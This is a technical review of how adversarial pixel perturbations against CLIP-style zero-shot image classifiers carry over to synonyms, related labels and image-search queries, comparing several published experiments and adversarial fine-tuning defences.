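# Transfer of adversarial image perturbations between related labels in zero-shot image classifiers

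## What does it mean for an attack on one label to affect another?

A zero-shot image classifier picks the label that best matches an image from any list of text labels, without being trained on that list. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Like other neural networks that work on images, CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are changes to an image's pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, that make the model give a wrong answer.

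Cross-label transfer is the effect of an adversarial perturbation on labels that were not used to make it. A conventional classifier has a fixed set of classes, so an attack can only move an image from one of those classes to another. CLIP's users choose their own labels, including ones the attacker never considered. About a week after CLIP's release, Stanislav Fort, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, altered a picture of an airplane until CLIP labelled it "frog". When he replaced the list of labels with different words for the same things, CLIP labelled the altered picture "toad", a word he had not used in making it.

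### How CLIP scores an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in a shared space. Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other images' captions.

To classify an image, the user puts each label into a template such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds the result. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that these text embeddings serve the same function as the trained weights in a conventional classifier. A label's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the image's. To compute it, the classifier scales both embeddings to length 1, so that only their directions matter, then multiplies them number by number and adds up the products.

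Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's scores fall in a narrow band. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, scored ten famous paintings against their titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the other nine. Even a very good match stays far below 1 because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap.

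Since the differences are so small, CLIP magnifies them before turning them into probabilities. It learns the magnification during training, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives it as a factor of 100. The probability of label $c$ comes from a softmax over the label set, the list of labels in use:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

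Here $s_c$ is the score of label $c$, and the sum is over every label in the set. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score, which also has the highest probability.

Suppose an image scores 0.27 for "airplane" and 0.20 for "frog". The gap is 0.07, so the odds are $e^{7}$, or about 1,100 to 1, in favour of airplane. A reported confidence of 99.9% can thus rest on a gap of seven hundredths. (Some papers leave the factor out. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, print the softmax without it, which would make the odds 1.07 to 1. Airplane still wins.)

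Adding 0.05 to both scores raises them to 0.32 and 0.25, but the gap is still 0.07 and the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. The extra 0.05 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction by $e^{5}$, which cancels. Any equal rise in all the labels' scores therefore leaves the classification unchanged.

### Classification and search

Image search uses the same scores as classification but behaves quite differently. If the scores are arranged in a table with a row for each image and a column for each text, a classifier picks the label with the highest score in an image's row, while a search system ranks all the images by their scores in one text's column, from highest to lowest.

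Adding 0.05 to every score of one image doesn't change the order of the labels in its row, but it moves the image up in every column. The airplane picture that scored 0.20 for "frog" now scores 0.25, so in a search for frogs it ranks above every picture that scored between those two values. It also moves up in searches for trucks or wedding cakes.

Images can have such an advantage without any attack. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) reports that an unmodified CLIP model matches some photographs to more than 100 different captions each. To correct this, the paper uses a set of reference queries to estimate a constant bias for each image, then subtracts that bias from the image's scores. This changes search results but would not change how an image is classified, because it subtracts the same amount from every label's score.

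### How an attacker makes a perturbation

The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the most an attacker may change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 1/255 lets each value move by one step. Freiberger and colleagues allowed 15/255 in one of their attacks, and the resulting image still looked like a natural picture, though with odd patterns.

Attacks are either targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack raises the score of a chosen wrong label, as when Fort got the classifier to label the airplane image a frog. An untargeted attack only has to make any one of the wrong labels score higher than the true label.

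The standard method for both is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a rule for getting from one version of the image to the next:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $x$ is the original.
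- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model, with its weights $\theta$, does worse on the true label $y$.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which gives for every pixel value how fast the loss would grow if that value went up.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step, $\alpha$.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, here those in which no pixel value moves by more than ε, and $\Pi$ pulls any value that has overshot back to the limit.

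This formula describes an untargeted attack. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the wrong label the attacker wants and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Both attacks need the gradient, which normally requires access to the model's weights. Such access is a realistic assumption for CLIP because OpenAI published its weights. Fort used a simpler version with no projection step, and so no fixed budget. It typically raised the target label's probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps.

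The choice of loss affects cross-label transfer. Dong and colleagues use the cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all the labels. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks whose loss is only the cosine dissimilarity between the image and the true label's prompt. By the algebra above, a shift shared by all labels leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so it doesn't help an attack on the cross-entropy, but it helps an attack on the cosine alone as much as an equal shift confined to the true label.

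Cross-entropy also penalizes high scores for the other labels on the list. Fort used the ten labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. "Frog" is the only amphibian among them, so his loss did not penalize a high score for "toad". If both words had been on the list and "frog" had been the target, a higher score for "toad" would have increased the loss.

### General rise and specific rise

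The change that a perturbation makes to the score of label $c$ has two parts:

$$\Delta_c = g + r_c$$

The general rise, $g$, is the part that all labels share. The specific rise, $r_c$, is what label $c$ receives beyond that, and transfer between related labels in any interesting sense means that $r_c$ is large for relatives of the target and near zero for everything else. (In practice $g$ has to be an average over some set of labels, and its value depends on which ones go in.)

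Some made-up scores for the airplane picture show how the parts combine. The third column adds a general rise of 0.05. The last column adds the same general rise plus a specific rise of 0.08 for "frog" and 0.06 for "toad".

| Label | Original image | General rise only | General and specific rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| frog | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| toad | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
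| truck | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

In the last column "frog" scores higher than "airplane", so the targeted attack has worked. The score for "toad" has also risen, by 0.11, but a user who offers CLIP only "airplane" and "toad" still gets "airplane", at odds of about 7 to 1, down from about 3,000 to 1 for the original image. The perturbation has affected the score for "toad" but not the classification. In a search for toads, however, a score of 0.30 could well rank the picture above a photo of a real toad that scores 0.28. The score for "truck" has risen by 0.05 even though trucks are unrelated to frogs, so a higher score for "toad" proves little unless an unrelated label is also checked.

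An experiment on image search comes close to separating the two parts of the rise. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) perturbed images with a budget of 16/255 so that each would rank highly for many searches at once. They call such an image an adversarial hub. Their main tests used ImageBind, which embeds images and text in one space as CLIP does, with a gallery of 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions as search queries. To make a hub, they averaged the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen captions and moved the image towards that average. One hub came first for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions, while the unaltered photograph that came first most often did so for 102. These rankings did not require high scores by everyday standards. An image aligned with the average scored 0.392 with the captions, while real photographs averaged 0.311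 with their own.

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for a single concept, using only captions that contained a given word or that lay close together in the embedding space. They then applied a defence that adjusts an image's score according to how well the image matches a bank of typical queries, which discounts any similarity it has to queries in general. With the defence, the share of captions for which the all-purpose hubs ranked first fell from 85.1% to zero. The defence had little effect on hubs built for a cluster of similar captions, which ranked first for 100% of their intended captions without it and 95.3% with it. For hubs built around a single word, the figures were 28.6% and 22.9%.

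The match with general and specific rise is not exact. Without the defence, the cluster hubs also came first for 8.6% of all captions, most of which were unrelated to the cluster. The defence reduced this to 0.1%. Some general rise seems to have accompanied the specific one, and there is no reason to expect attacks on a single label to be any more specific.

### Which labels count as related

Most experiments use WordNet to decide which labels are related. WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups synonyms and links each group to broader and narrower ones. For example, one path runs from animal to mammal to canine to wolf. "Canine" is a hypernym of "wolf", and "wolf" is its hyponym. In classification, canine is called a superclass and wolf a base class. Wolf and fox are siblings because they share the superclass canine. ImageNet, the image collection used in many of these experiments,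 takes its labels from WordNet, so they already have a hierarchy. For collections without one, Dong and colleagues had ChatGPT propose superclasses and checked them manually, so "superclass" does not mean quite the same thing in every dataset.

A perturbation made for one label can carry over in three directions:

- to other wordings of the label, as from "cat" to "kitty";
- to siblings, as from "wolf" to "fox";
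- up or down the hierarchy, as from "wolf" to "canine" or from "canine" to "wolf".

The boundaries between these relations are somewhat unclear. Fort treats "toad" as a synonym for "frog", but a zoologist might call it a sibling. CLIP's scores also may not follow the tree, since *Generative Models* points out that CLIP is trained only on which caption belongs to which image.

It also matters whether the attack raises a score or lowers one. For a targeted attack towards "wolf", the question is whether the scores for "fox" and "canine" also rise. An untargeted attack on a picture of a wolf may succeed by changing the predicted base class to "fox", in which case the superclass "canine" is still correct.

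In most of the literature on adversarial images, "transfer" means that a perturbation made on one model also works on another. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), for instance, claims transfer across datasets, domains and models for its attacks on CLIP. Cross-label transfer means that a perturbation made for one label also affects other labels on the same model. An attack can do well at one kind of transfer and badly at the other. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial hubs generalised from 100 captions to tens of thousands on the model used to make them. Hubs made on substitute models ranked first for 76.2% of captions on one version of OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, but for only 0.1% on another version with a different image encoder.

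## Does an attack on one wording of a label carry over to other wordings?

Fort's experiment seems to have been the first to test whether an attack carries over to other wordings. With the original ten labels, CLIP classified 87.37% of the unaltered test images correctly. After each targeted attack, Fort replaced the whole label set with words of similar meaning, such as "kitty" for "cat", "hound" for "dog" and "car" for "automobile". The attack carried over if CLIP matched the original image to the new word for its own class and the altered image to the new word for the target. Fort reports that attacks carried over to synonyms such as "toad".

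Fort then tried a third label set of long, indirect descriptions. "Cat" became "a domesticated feline creature that eats mice and meows", and "dog" became "a four legged creature that barks". In his example, he altered an image of an airplane to match "deer". With the new labels, CLIP matched the original to "vehicle that flies in the air" and the altered image to "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". He writes that attacks still carried over to such descriptions, but "to a much lower extent". He concluded that the model matches the altered image to the target concept, whatever the label's exact words.

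The post gives examples but no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the attack carried over from "frog" to "toad", or how much less it carried over to descriptions. Fort also reports CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images only for the original ten words. If CLIP is worse at matching unaltered images to long descriptions, some of the decline is unrelated to the attack.

The attack may also have given the target only a small lead over the other labels. CLIP usually multiplies its similarity scores by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a target with a probability of 90% can lead the runner-up by as little as 0.022 in similarity. Rewording the labels slightly changes the scores of the target and its rivals, and those changes could easily exceed 0.022. Fort could push the probability higher because he set no limit on how much the pixel values could change, and a larger lead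 would presumably survive more rewording.

### Changing the words around the class name

In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) measured success rates for a smaller change of wording. They kept the class name and varied the words in front of it, using six versions: the class name alone, "a photo of a", "an image of a", "this is a photo of a", a string of random letters, and a string of random digits. They made untargeted attacks with each version and had CLIP classify the attacked images with every version, for 36 combinations.

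The measure was robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, averaged over 11 datasets. A low figure means that the attack worked. The budget appears to have been 4/255, since the figures match those the paper reports elsewhere for that budget. When the classifier used "a photo of a", the results were:

| Words before the class name in the attack | Robust accuracy |
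|---|---|
| "a photo of a" | 10.40% |
| "an image of a" | 10.59% |
| "this is a photo of a" | 10.67% |
| none | 11.32% |
| random digits | 12.56% |
| random letters | 13.61% |

Without an attack, the model's accuracy was about 33% with hand-written prompts. An attack made with the classifier's own wording lowered it by about 23 percentage points, and one made with random letters in front of the class name still lowered it by about 19. The class name evidently accounts for most of the attack's effect.

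Li and colleagues instead conclude that an attacker needs to know the user's prompt, because the matching wording gave the strongest attack in five of the six cases. This is true for an attacker who wants the last few points, but among the four ordinary wordings, using the wrong one never weakened the attack by more than 0.92 points.

Li and colleagues' result may not hold for the standard CLIP model, because they used an image encoder that had already gone through adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked images so that the model classifies them correctly. Perturbations that still work on such a model may be less tied to particular words than those that work on standard CLIP.

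### Lowering a score under long descriptions

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that an attack made with a single template often overfits to its phrasing and fails to transfer even to "An image of a {label}". Li and colleagues' results contradict that example. An attack made with "a photo of a" left 10.47% of images correctly classified under "an image of a", compared with 10.42% for an attack made with "an image of a" itself.

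Zhang and colleagues' evidence concerns much larger changes. They took images from six animal classes in ImageNet and used projected gradient descent to lower the true label's score under one template. They then compared each image's score before and after the attack, calculating it in three ways. With the template used in the attack, the score fell for 100% of the images.

The second measure was CuPL (customized prompts via language models), which replaces the template with sentences that a language model writes about the class, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". Scores fell for only 64.8% of the attacked images under CuPL. The third was WCA (weighted visual-text cross alignment), which cuts the image into random crops and compares them with descriptions like CuPL's. Scores fell for 28.6% of the attacked images under WCA.

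The WCA result is weak evidence about the effect of wording. WCA and CuPL use the same kind of text, so the further drop from 64.8% with CuPL to 28.6% with WCA probably comes from WCA's cropping and weighting. The attacker tuned the perturbation to the whole image, and a crop gives the encoder a different input.

The CuPL figure does concern wording, but at 64.8% it is low. If the perturbation had no systematic effect on a description's score, the score would be expected to fall about half the time, and 64.8% is only modestly higher than that.

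### Why some scores rose

It may seem odd that an attack meant to lower the score for "dog" could raise the score for a description of a dog. This can happen because the description's embedding points only partly in the same direction as the template's. Suppose the cosine similarity between the two text embeddings is $\rho$. The image's score with the description is then

$$s_d = \rho\, s_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s_u$$

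where $s_t$ is its score with the template and $s_u$ is its score with the part of the description that the template lacks (strictly, a direction at right angles to the template's embedding).

The attack lowers $s_t$ but doesn't constrain $s_u$. If $\rho = 0.8$, for example, and the attack lowers the template's score by 0.10, the first term falls by 0.08. The second term has a weight of 0.6, so the description's score rises overall if $s_u$ rises by more than about 0.13. This can happen because moving an image's embedding away from the template moves it towards something else, and sometimes the description lies partly in that direction.

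CLIP's confidence in a label also depends on the scores of the other labels. Zhang and colleagues compare only the true label's scores, so the higher scores don't support their interpretation that CLIP becomes more confident in the right answer after the attack. Suppose the attack raises a dog image's score for the dog descriptions from 0.28 to 0.29 and its score for the cat descriptions from 0.22 to 0.31. The classifier would then favor cat at odds of about 7 to 1, even though the score for dog rose. The score for dog could also fall to 0.25 and still be higher than every other label's.

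### Do the results conflict?

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Experiment | Effect sought | Change of wording | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | raise a wrong label | synonyms, then long descriptions | examples of changed labels | synonyms carry over, descriptions less |
| Li and colleagues | make the true label lose | words around the class name | images still classified correctly | at most 0.92 points lost between ordinary wordings |
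| Zhang and colleagues | lower the true label | template to long descriptions | images whose score fell | 64.8% |

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that raising a label's score carries over better than lowering it. The equation above gives no reason to expect this for the scores themselves, since a description's score changes by the same fraction $\rho$ of the template's change whether the template's score rises or falls. But the classification also depends on the scores of rival labels. A targeted attack moves the image towards one label until it beats all the others, so a synonym of that label starts with an advantage. An attack that only lowers the true label's score doesn't favour any particular replacement, so with a new label set, the image is misclassified only if some rival happens to overtake the true label.

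Still, direction can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also attacked the true label, and their attacks carried over almost completely from one ordinary template to another. A likelier reason for the weak CuPL result is the size of the change in wording. A sentence about beavers and ducks' bills is much further from "a photo of a platypus" than "an image of a platypus" is. CuPL resembles Fort's third label set in this respect, and attacks carried over less well there too. If this is right, the experiments consistently show that small changes in wording make little difference and that long descriptions weaken the effect.

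The perturbation budget may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues don't state a budget for the comparison, but they used 1/255 for most of their other experiments, which is a quarter of what Li and colleagues appear to have used in their test. With a smaller budget, the template's score would probably fall less, so a smaller rise in $s_u$ would cancel the effect on the description.

Li and colleagues never replaced the class name, so the claim that attacks carry over to synonyms such as "toad" is still supported only by Fort's examples. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many of their attacked images CLIP misclassified when it used CuPL's descriptions, a figure that would show whether long descriptions protect a user.

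### Attacking several descriptions at once

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how attacks carry over because they use them to train a more robust model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that supervised methods of adversarial fine-tuning for CLIP use class templates to guide the training. If attacks made with one template are too narrow, training on them might protect the model too narrowly. The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), makes each attack against several descriptions of the class:

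1. A language model describes each class. In the version called SAFT-L, it answers the question "What does a {label} look like?" In SAFT-M, GPT-4o-mini also sees five images of the class and describes what sets it apart from other objects.
2. A filter compares each description with the label, using CLIP's text encoder, and keeps the five closest. This is meant to remove mistakes, such as a description of a dog as a winged mythical creature.
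3. The attack changes the image so as to lower its average score across the five descriptions.
4. The training adjusts the image encoder to raise that average again for the attacked image, and the process repeats with new images.

With $K$ descriptions, the attack in the third step maximizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, t_m\big)$$

where $f(x+\delta)$ is the embedding of the image $x$ with perturbation $\delta$, and $t_m$ is the embedding of description $m$. Once all the embeddings have length 1, the average of the $K$ scores equals the image embedding multiplied by the average of the $K$ text embeddings. The attack therefore still has a single direction to move away from, one that lies in the middle of the descriptions. The adversarial hubs relied on the same arithmetic.

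This makes the attack less dependent on the wording of one sentence, but it doesn't guarantee that every description's score falls. The filter also makes the descriptions less varied, because it keeps the ones that CLIP already places closest to the label.

### How well the training works

The main experiment fine-tuned a version of CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested it on 15 other datasets. Both the training and the test used a budget of 1/255. SAFT uses the training loss of an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, which makes its attacks with a single template, so the comparison between those two comes closest to isolating the effect of the descriptions. The averages over the 15 datasets were:

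| Training method | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 6.62% | 52.72% |
| FARE | 17.88% | 58.68% |
| TeCoA | 26.00% | 43.08% |
| PMG-AFT | 27.54% | 37.42% |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.50% | 54.58% |
| SAFT-M | 33.78% | 56.01% |
| SAFT-L | 35.35% | 55.27% |

The paper's headline result is SAFT-L's lead of 3.85 points over TGA-ZSR, but the size of the lead depends on the attack used in the test. It shrank to 1.17 points against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and grew to 7.51 points against Carlini and Wagner's attack, another established method.

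The ranking also changed when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the full ImageNet dataset for one pass through the data. PMG-AFT then had the highest accuracy on attacked images, at 32.78%, followed by SAFT-M at 31.67%. SAFT-L reached 30.82%, slightly below TeCoA, which uses one fixed template, and level with FARE, whose attacks use no text. Both versions of SAFT kept much higher accuracy on unaltered images than PMG-AFT, TeCoA and FARE, so their main advantage on ImageNet is that they lose less ordinary accuracy for a similar level of robustness.

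It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from having several descriptions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number from one to ten and measured average accuracy on attacked images across four datasets. Accuracy was 50.26% with one description, 43.87% with three, 53.21% with five and 45.11% with ten. If a wider range of wordings made the model robust, accuracy should rise more or less steadily and then level off. TGA-ZSR, which uses a single template, averages about 47.1% on the same datasets. SAFT scores higher than that with one description, but lower with three, four, seven, nine or ten. Three of the four datasets are also among the 15 in the main comparison, so choosing five descriptions may have inflated SAFT's results there.

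The quality of the text seems to matter more than the quantity. Leaving out the filter reduced SAFT-L's average over the 15 datasets from 35.35% to 33.64%. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions had a larger effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images was 51.91% with descriptions from Qwen3-4B-instruct, a small language model, and 44.96% with descriptions from the related model Qwen3-4B.

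### Does the protection carry over to new wordings?

TGA-ZSR was trained with only one template, but switching to another lowered its average accuracy on attacked images by at most about three points. This is evidence against the idea that training on one template gives narrow protection. Zhang and colleagues tested the training template, "This is a photo of a {label}", and 12 new ones, including "a plastic {label}" and "a tattoo of the {label}". Average accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 was 46.78% with the training template and ranged from 43.62% to 46.82% with the new ones.

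SAFT-L scored higher than TGA-ZSR on every template, with 53.19% on the training template and between 49.99% and 53.39% on the others. Its lead was nearly the same on the training template (6.41 points) as on the 12 new ones (6.35 points on average). SAFT therefore made the model more robust overall but not noticeably less sensitive to the choice of template. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the words around the class name have little effect on an attack, and it weakens the argument that training on single-template attacks fails because those attacks overfit to phrasing.

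Changing the template is a mild test because the class name stays the same. Captions vary much more, and Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the fine-tuned encoders matched images with captions in three collections under AutoAttack. SAFT-L found the right match more often than TGA-ZSR in every case, by 1.09 to 2.72 percentage points. The gap was smallest for finding COCO images from their captions, where SAFT-L succeeded 35.36% of the time and TGA-ZSR 34.27%.

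## Does it carry over to other members of the same category?

An attack that carries over between sibling labels, such as "beagle" and "poodle", reaches further than one that carries over to a new wording, such as "kitty" for "cat", because siblings refer to different things. Most of the evidence comes from *CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023), which optimized each of its fooling master images to score highly on many labels at once, then scored the images on labels left out of the optimization.

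### Raising the lowest score

To make a fooling master image $x$ for the labels $c_1, \dots, c_n$, Freiberger and colleagues minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{k}\, s(x, c_k)$$

where $s(x, c_k)$ is the image's score with label $c_k$. Minimizing this loss maximizes the lowest score on the list.

They use the lowest score because they want the image to beat real images on every label, and an average can hide a failure. Suppose real images score 0.27 on each of two labels. An attack image that scores 0.40 and 0.20 has an average of 0.30, but it loses to the real images on the second label. One that scores 0.29 on both has a lower average and beats them on both. (The adversarial hubs described earlier do use an average, so they can come first for most captions and still fail on some.)

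As with attacks on the cosine similarity alone, a general rise lowers this loss as much as an equal rise confined to the targets.

Freiberger and colleagues minimized the loss in three ways:

- Gradient descent starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the lowest score.
- Projected gradient descent starts from an existing picture, with a budget of 15/255.
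- Evolutionary search generates candidate images with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and draws each new batch from the region of the best-scoring ones.

The evolutionary search needs only CLIP's scores, not its gradients, but it is slow. It scored about 1.4 million candidates to produce one image (28 per round for 50,000 rounds). Projected gradient descent took 1,000 steps, but it gave poor results with budgets of 10/255 or less, so the results below may not apply to the budgets of 1/255 to 4/255 used in the experiments on wording.

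### Twenty-five random classes

Freiberger and colleagues picked 25 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and made one image with each method, using ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP. They measured success by the percentage of outperformed images (POI), the share of real images of a class that score lower on their own label than the attack image does.

| Method | POI on the 25 targeted classes | POI on the 975 untargeted classes |
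|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 74.02% |

The test set has 50 photographs of each class, or 1,250 for the 25 targets. A POI of 99.92% means that only one photograph matched its own label at least as well as the attack image did, compared with 26 for the evolutionary search.

The figures for the 975 untargeted classes are more surprising. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that they are high because many of these classes are related in WordNet to one of the 25 targets, which is probably part of the explanation. ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, so 25 classes chosen at random would include about three breeds, and every other breed would then have a related class among the targets.

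But dogs make up only a little over a tenth of the classes, and relatives alone can't account for such high figures. If the attack had no effect on a label, the attack image would rarely match it better than a real photograph of the class does, and the POI for that class would be close to zero. An average of 88.63% means the attack must have raised the scores of at least 88.63% of the untargeted classes. It's hard to believe that nearly nine-tenths of ImageNet's classes are close relatives of 25 random ones. They might be if "related" covered ties as loose as both being man-made objects, but then a rise among related labels would hardly differ from a general rise.

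The scores also suggest that most of the rise was general. The image from the evolutionary search scored about 0.30 on its targets. On untargeted labels, it mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, with a mean of about 0.27. Freiberger and colleagues don't report what an ordinary photograph scores on labels that don't fit it, but in their experiment with famous paintings, which used a closely related version of CLIP, no painting scored above 0.20 with another painting's title. If we take 0.20 as a rough and generous baseline, scores on the untargeted labels rose by about 0.07 on average, and scores on the targets rose by only 0.03 more.

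POI can't separate the two parts of the rise, because it compares different images on a single label, as a search system does.

### From 25 targets to 1,000

Freiberger and colleagues also varied the number of targets from 25 to 100, and the average target score changed little. It fell at 50, rose slightly at 75 and fell slightly at 100. They attribute this stability to relatedness too, arguing that an image that already scores well on some labels needs little change to score well on related ones.

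They then used projected gradient descent to target up to 1,000 classes. For each number of targets, they made ten images with different starting points and class orderings. Scores declined as the number of targets grew, but even the images that targeted all 1,000 classes scored as well as or better than most real images did on their own labels.

This result is another reason to doubt that relatedness explains the 25-class test. An image that targets all 1,000 ImageNet classes leaves none untargeted, and any rise shared by all their labels is general by definition. Such a rise can evidently be large enough for an image to beat most real photographs. The 25-target images may not have worked the same way, but their high POI on untargeted classes could have arisen without any special effect on related classes.

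### Leaving out half of a category

Freiberger and colleagues tested relatedness more directly using the WordNet hyponyms of "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". For each noun, they used projected gradient descent to make an image that targeted half of the hyponyms, then scored it on the other half. With a few exceptions, the left-out terms scored only slightly lower than the targeted ones, and some scored just as high. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that fooling master images generalize to related labels they were not optimized for, though the abstract of their published version says more cautiously that the images "potentially generalize" to related captions.

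This test suits the question better than the one with random classes because every left-out label is related to the targets. But it includes no unrelated labels. The left-out half of the dogs would score nearly as high as the targeted half whether the attack raised dog labels specifically or every label in the dictionary.

Freiberger and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations with the images they already had, by scoring the dog image on vegetables, vehicles and instruments, and doing the same for the other three images. If the dog image had scored 0.30 on the left-out dogs and 0.20 on vegetables, the transfer would have been specific to the category. Scores of 0.30 and 0.29 would have indicated a general rise.

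The paper presents the result as a plot, without averages or a measure of the gap between the two halves. It also reports only one way of dividing each list, which by chance could have made the gap look smaller than it usually is.

Shared words are another possible problem. WordNet's hyponyms of "dog" include "hunting dog", "working dog" and "toy dog". If an image perturbed to match "hunting dog" also scores well on "working dog", the word "dog" may be responsible, and the result would resemble the earlier ones on changes of wording. "Beagle" and "poodle" would be a stricter test because they share no words.

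### An unrelated prompt among the paintings

In the experiment with famous paintings, Freiberger and colleagues used each of the three methods to make an image that targeted the titles and artists of ten paintings. All three images scored higher on each painting's title than the painting itself did. The researchers also scored the images and the paintings on one label from outside the targeted category, "Random noise image", which they had left out of the optimization.

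| | Paintings' titles | "Random noise image" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Real paintings | 0.27 to 0.33 with their own, 0.03 to 0.20 with others | 0.12 to 0.18 |

The attack images scored about 0.10 higher than the paintings on a prompt unrelated to art, which suggests that the attack raises scores in general. On the titles, they scored about 0.32 higher than a painting does on another painting's title, going by the midpoints of the ranges. The general rise would then account for a little under a third of the increase on the titles, a smaller share than the ImageNet scores suggest.

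This estimate depends on a weak control, because a single prompt can't show how unrelated labels behave on average. "Random noise image" is also a worse choice than a prompt like "A bowl of soup", since it may describe the altered images. The image made by gradient descent looks like pure noise, so a high score on that prompt may be correct. Projected gradient descent adds odd patterns to a picture, which could also make the prompt fit better.

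A further test by Freiberger and colleagues makes the control harder to interpret. They blurred one small square of each attack image at a time and measured how the image's scores changed. Blurring any part of an image lowered its scores on the titles by 0.1 to 0.2, but changed its score for "Random noise image" much less. For the image made by projected gradient descent, blurring often raised that score. If a single shift in the embedding had raised the scores for both the titles and the noise prompt, blurring should have lowered both. The noise prompt may have scored highly for some other reason.

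### Captions about one concept

The adversarial hubs of Zhang and colleagues allow a better comparison between related and unrelated text, although they concern image search. Hubs built around a single word appeared in the top ten results for 61.7% of the captions containing that word, but for only 0.7% of all captions, most of which were unrelated to it. Their median rank among the 5,000 photographs was about 51 for captions with the word and about 912 for all captions, compared with about 2,500 for an image with no advantage. The hubs therefore had some advantage even on unrelated captions, and a far greater one on captions about their concept.

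Zhang and colleagues built and tested these hubs on the same captions, so this was not a held-out test. In another experiment, which came closer to one, they built hubs from the captions of other collections and tested them on captions from COCO, the collection used in the main experiments. Some hubs used random captions. Others used only captions that contained a particular word or belonged to a particular cluster of similar captions, and they tested these only on COCO captions with the same word or in the same cluster. The table gives the share of test captions for which the hub came first.

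| Source of the captions | Random captions | Same word | Same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |
| AudioCaps (sounds) | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| MSR-VTT (videos) | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |

Hubs built for a concept did much better on new captions about that concept than hubs built from random captions did on COCO as a whole. For birds, the figures were 71.6% and 4.8%. A general rise can't easily explain this gap, because random captions from the same source should produce one too.

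A cluster of captions differs from a WordNet category. One cluster might contain "mountain climbing" and "camping", which resemble siblings, while another might contain many near-identical descriptions of a kitchen. The captions in a cluster also have similar embeddings by construction, so transfer between them is likely from the start, whereas two WordNet siblings may have less similar embeddings. The results for single words varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 31 percentage points, so some concepts carried over far better than others.

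### Attacks on a single label

All the fooling master images target many labels, and so do the hubs built from averages. An ordinary targeted attack has only one target and probably carries over less well. If an image has to score highly on 20 breeds of dog, the easiest way is to match what the breeds have in common, which a left-out breed is likely to share. An attack on "beagle" alone can also exploit whatever distinguishes beagles from other dogs, which doesn't raise the score for "poodle".

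In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, hubs (images perturbed to match many captions) ranked first for 85.1% of all captions when they were aimed at the average of 100 random captions. The share fell to 11.8%, or about 2,950 captions, when the target was the medoid, the single caption closest to the others. An attack on one text can therefore affect many others, but attacking the medoid affected far fewer than attacking the average, even though the medoid is the most typical caption of the 100.

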